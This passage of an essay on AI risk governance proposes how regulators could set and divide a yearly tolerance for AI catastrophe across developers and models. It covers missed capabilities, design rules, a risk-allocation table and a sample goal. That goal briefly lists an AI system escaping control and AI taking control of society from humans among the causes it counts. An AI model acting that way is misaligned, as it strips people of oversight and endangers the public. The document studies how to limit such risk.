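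Their criticism weakens the fifth step, because a developer that adds up only the dangers on its list could miss most of the risk. Suppose the listed dangers come to 1 in a million per year. The developer's tests have a 1 in 20 chance of missing a dangerous ability, and if they miss one, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 per year. This adds 1/20 × 1/10,000, or 5 in a million, which makes the total six times the original figure. Both new inputs are guesses, but if the developer leaves them out, it assumes that its tests never miss anything.

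### Capability thresholds and design rules

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because tests of a model's abilities are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. They also recommend principles of safe design, such as backup safeguards, systems that fail safely, and dividing power among decision-makers. Design rules helped make nuclear weapons and airliners safer, which supports this approach.

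But a design rule does not become stricter as use grows. Suppose a rule requires two independent safeguards, each of which lets through one dangerous request in 1,000. Together they let through one in a million. If users make 1,000 dangerous requests a year, the expected number that get through is 0.001. If they make 10 million, the expected number is 10, although the developer has followed the rule in both cases. A regulator with a limit on the total would know when to require a third safeguard.

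If even the first accident would be a catastrophe, regulators can't rely on tightening the rules after each one. They must decide in advance how strict the rules should be, and they can use a limit on total risk to do so. Inspectors can still check capability thresholds and design rules, which are easier to enforce than a probability.

### From the total to one model

The table divides a total risk of 1 in a million per year. It assumes ten developers with equal shares, each with four models in service. The percentages are invented, and a regulator could choose others.

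| Part of the total | Share | Permitted chance of catastrophe per year |
|---|---|---|
| All advanced AI | 100% | 1 in a million |
| Causes that belong to no single developer | 30% | 3 in 10 million |
| Reserve for newcomers | 20% | 2 in 10 million |
| Ten existing developers together | 50% | 5 in 10 million |
| One developer | 5% | 1 in 20 million |
| – its training and internal use | 2% | 1 in 50 million |
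| – dangers it has not identified | 1% | 1 in 100 million |
| – its four released models together | 2% | 1 in 50 million |
| One released model | 0.5% | 1 in 200 million |

The reserve has room for four newcomers with full shares. If a developer with four models released four more, each of the eight would have a limit of 1 in 400 million, and the total would not change. Equal shares would reward a company for splitting in two, so the regulator might instead divide the total in proportion to computing power.

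The developer could also divide its share by type of harm. Campos and colleagues suggest that a company that concentrates on programming might assign more of its share to the risk of cyber attacks. A combined limit lets companies choose how to divide it. The FAA once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gases and blast from a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total stayed about the same, but an operator could now take more of one risk if it took less of the others.

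Going further and setting a limit per run would make little sense. If customers started a million runs a day with one model, its share of the allowed risk would be about 1 in 73 million billion per run, and no test could distinguish that from a figure a million times higher.

A developer could not show today that a highly capable model meets even the per-model limit. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the developer's safety argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in a year if it is. The possibility of a flaw alone then adds 1 in a million to the annual risk, which is 200 times the model's share. For a much weaker model, the chance of catastrophe might be only 1 in a million even if the argument were flawed, which would add 1 in a billion and stay within the share. Capability thresholds help by identifying the models for which a flaw in the argument would matter most.

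With the same division, a highly capable model whose risk was 1 in a million per year would fit within its share only if the total were at least 1 in 5,000 per year. Many people would find that total unacceptable for a catastrophe. A government that agreed would have to restrict such models until the evidence improved. If it allowed the models anyway, it should state by how much the risk it was accepting exceeded its goal.

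### A complete goal

A goal for advanced AI with all six parts might read:

> The chance that advanced AI leads to an event that kills at least a million people, or permanently takes control of society away from humans, should not exceed one in a million per year. This limit covers all advanced AI together, whoever developed it, during training, internal use and public use, including released models that no developer controls. An event counts if it would not have happened without advanced AI, whether the cause is an accident, deliberate misuse, theft, sabotage, an AI system that escapes control, or something nobody foresaw. It counts towards the year in which the AI contributed to it, even if the harm comes later. This is a goal for governments, which will set separate binding limits for developers. Assessors independent of the developers should be 90 per cent confident that the true chance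 is no higher than one in a million per year.

The rule about years ensures that the goal covers a weapon that takes several years to build. Regulators would also have to define "advanced AI". They could first filter models by the computing power used to train them, then test those above a set threshold for dangerous abilities.

The goal sets the same limit for an event that kills a million people as for one that kills everyone, so extinction needs a stricter figure. According to NDTV, Russell has called on governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. The looser of his figures for extinction, 1 in 100 million per year, is 100 times stricter than the goal above. If the allowed probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, extinction would have to be 8,000 times less likely than an event that kills a million people, or 1 in 8 billion per year.

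Campos et al. and Koessler et al. agree that regulators have a better claim than companies to set these numbers, because the public bears the risk. Until regulators do, Campos et al. want each developer to consult the public, publish its own tolerance, and justify any large departure from other industries' standards.
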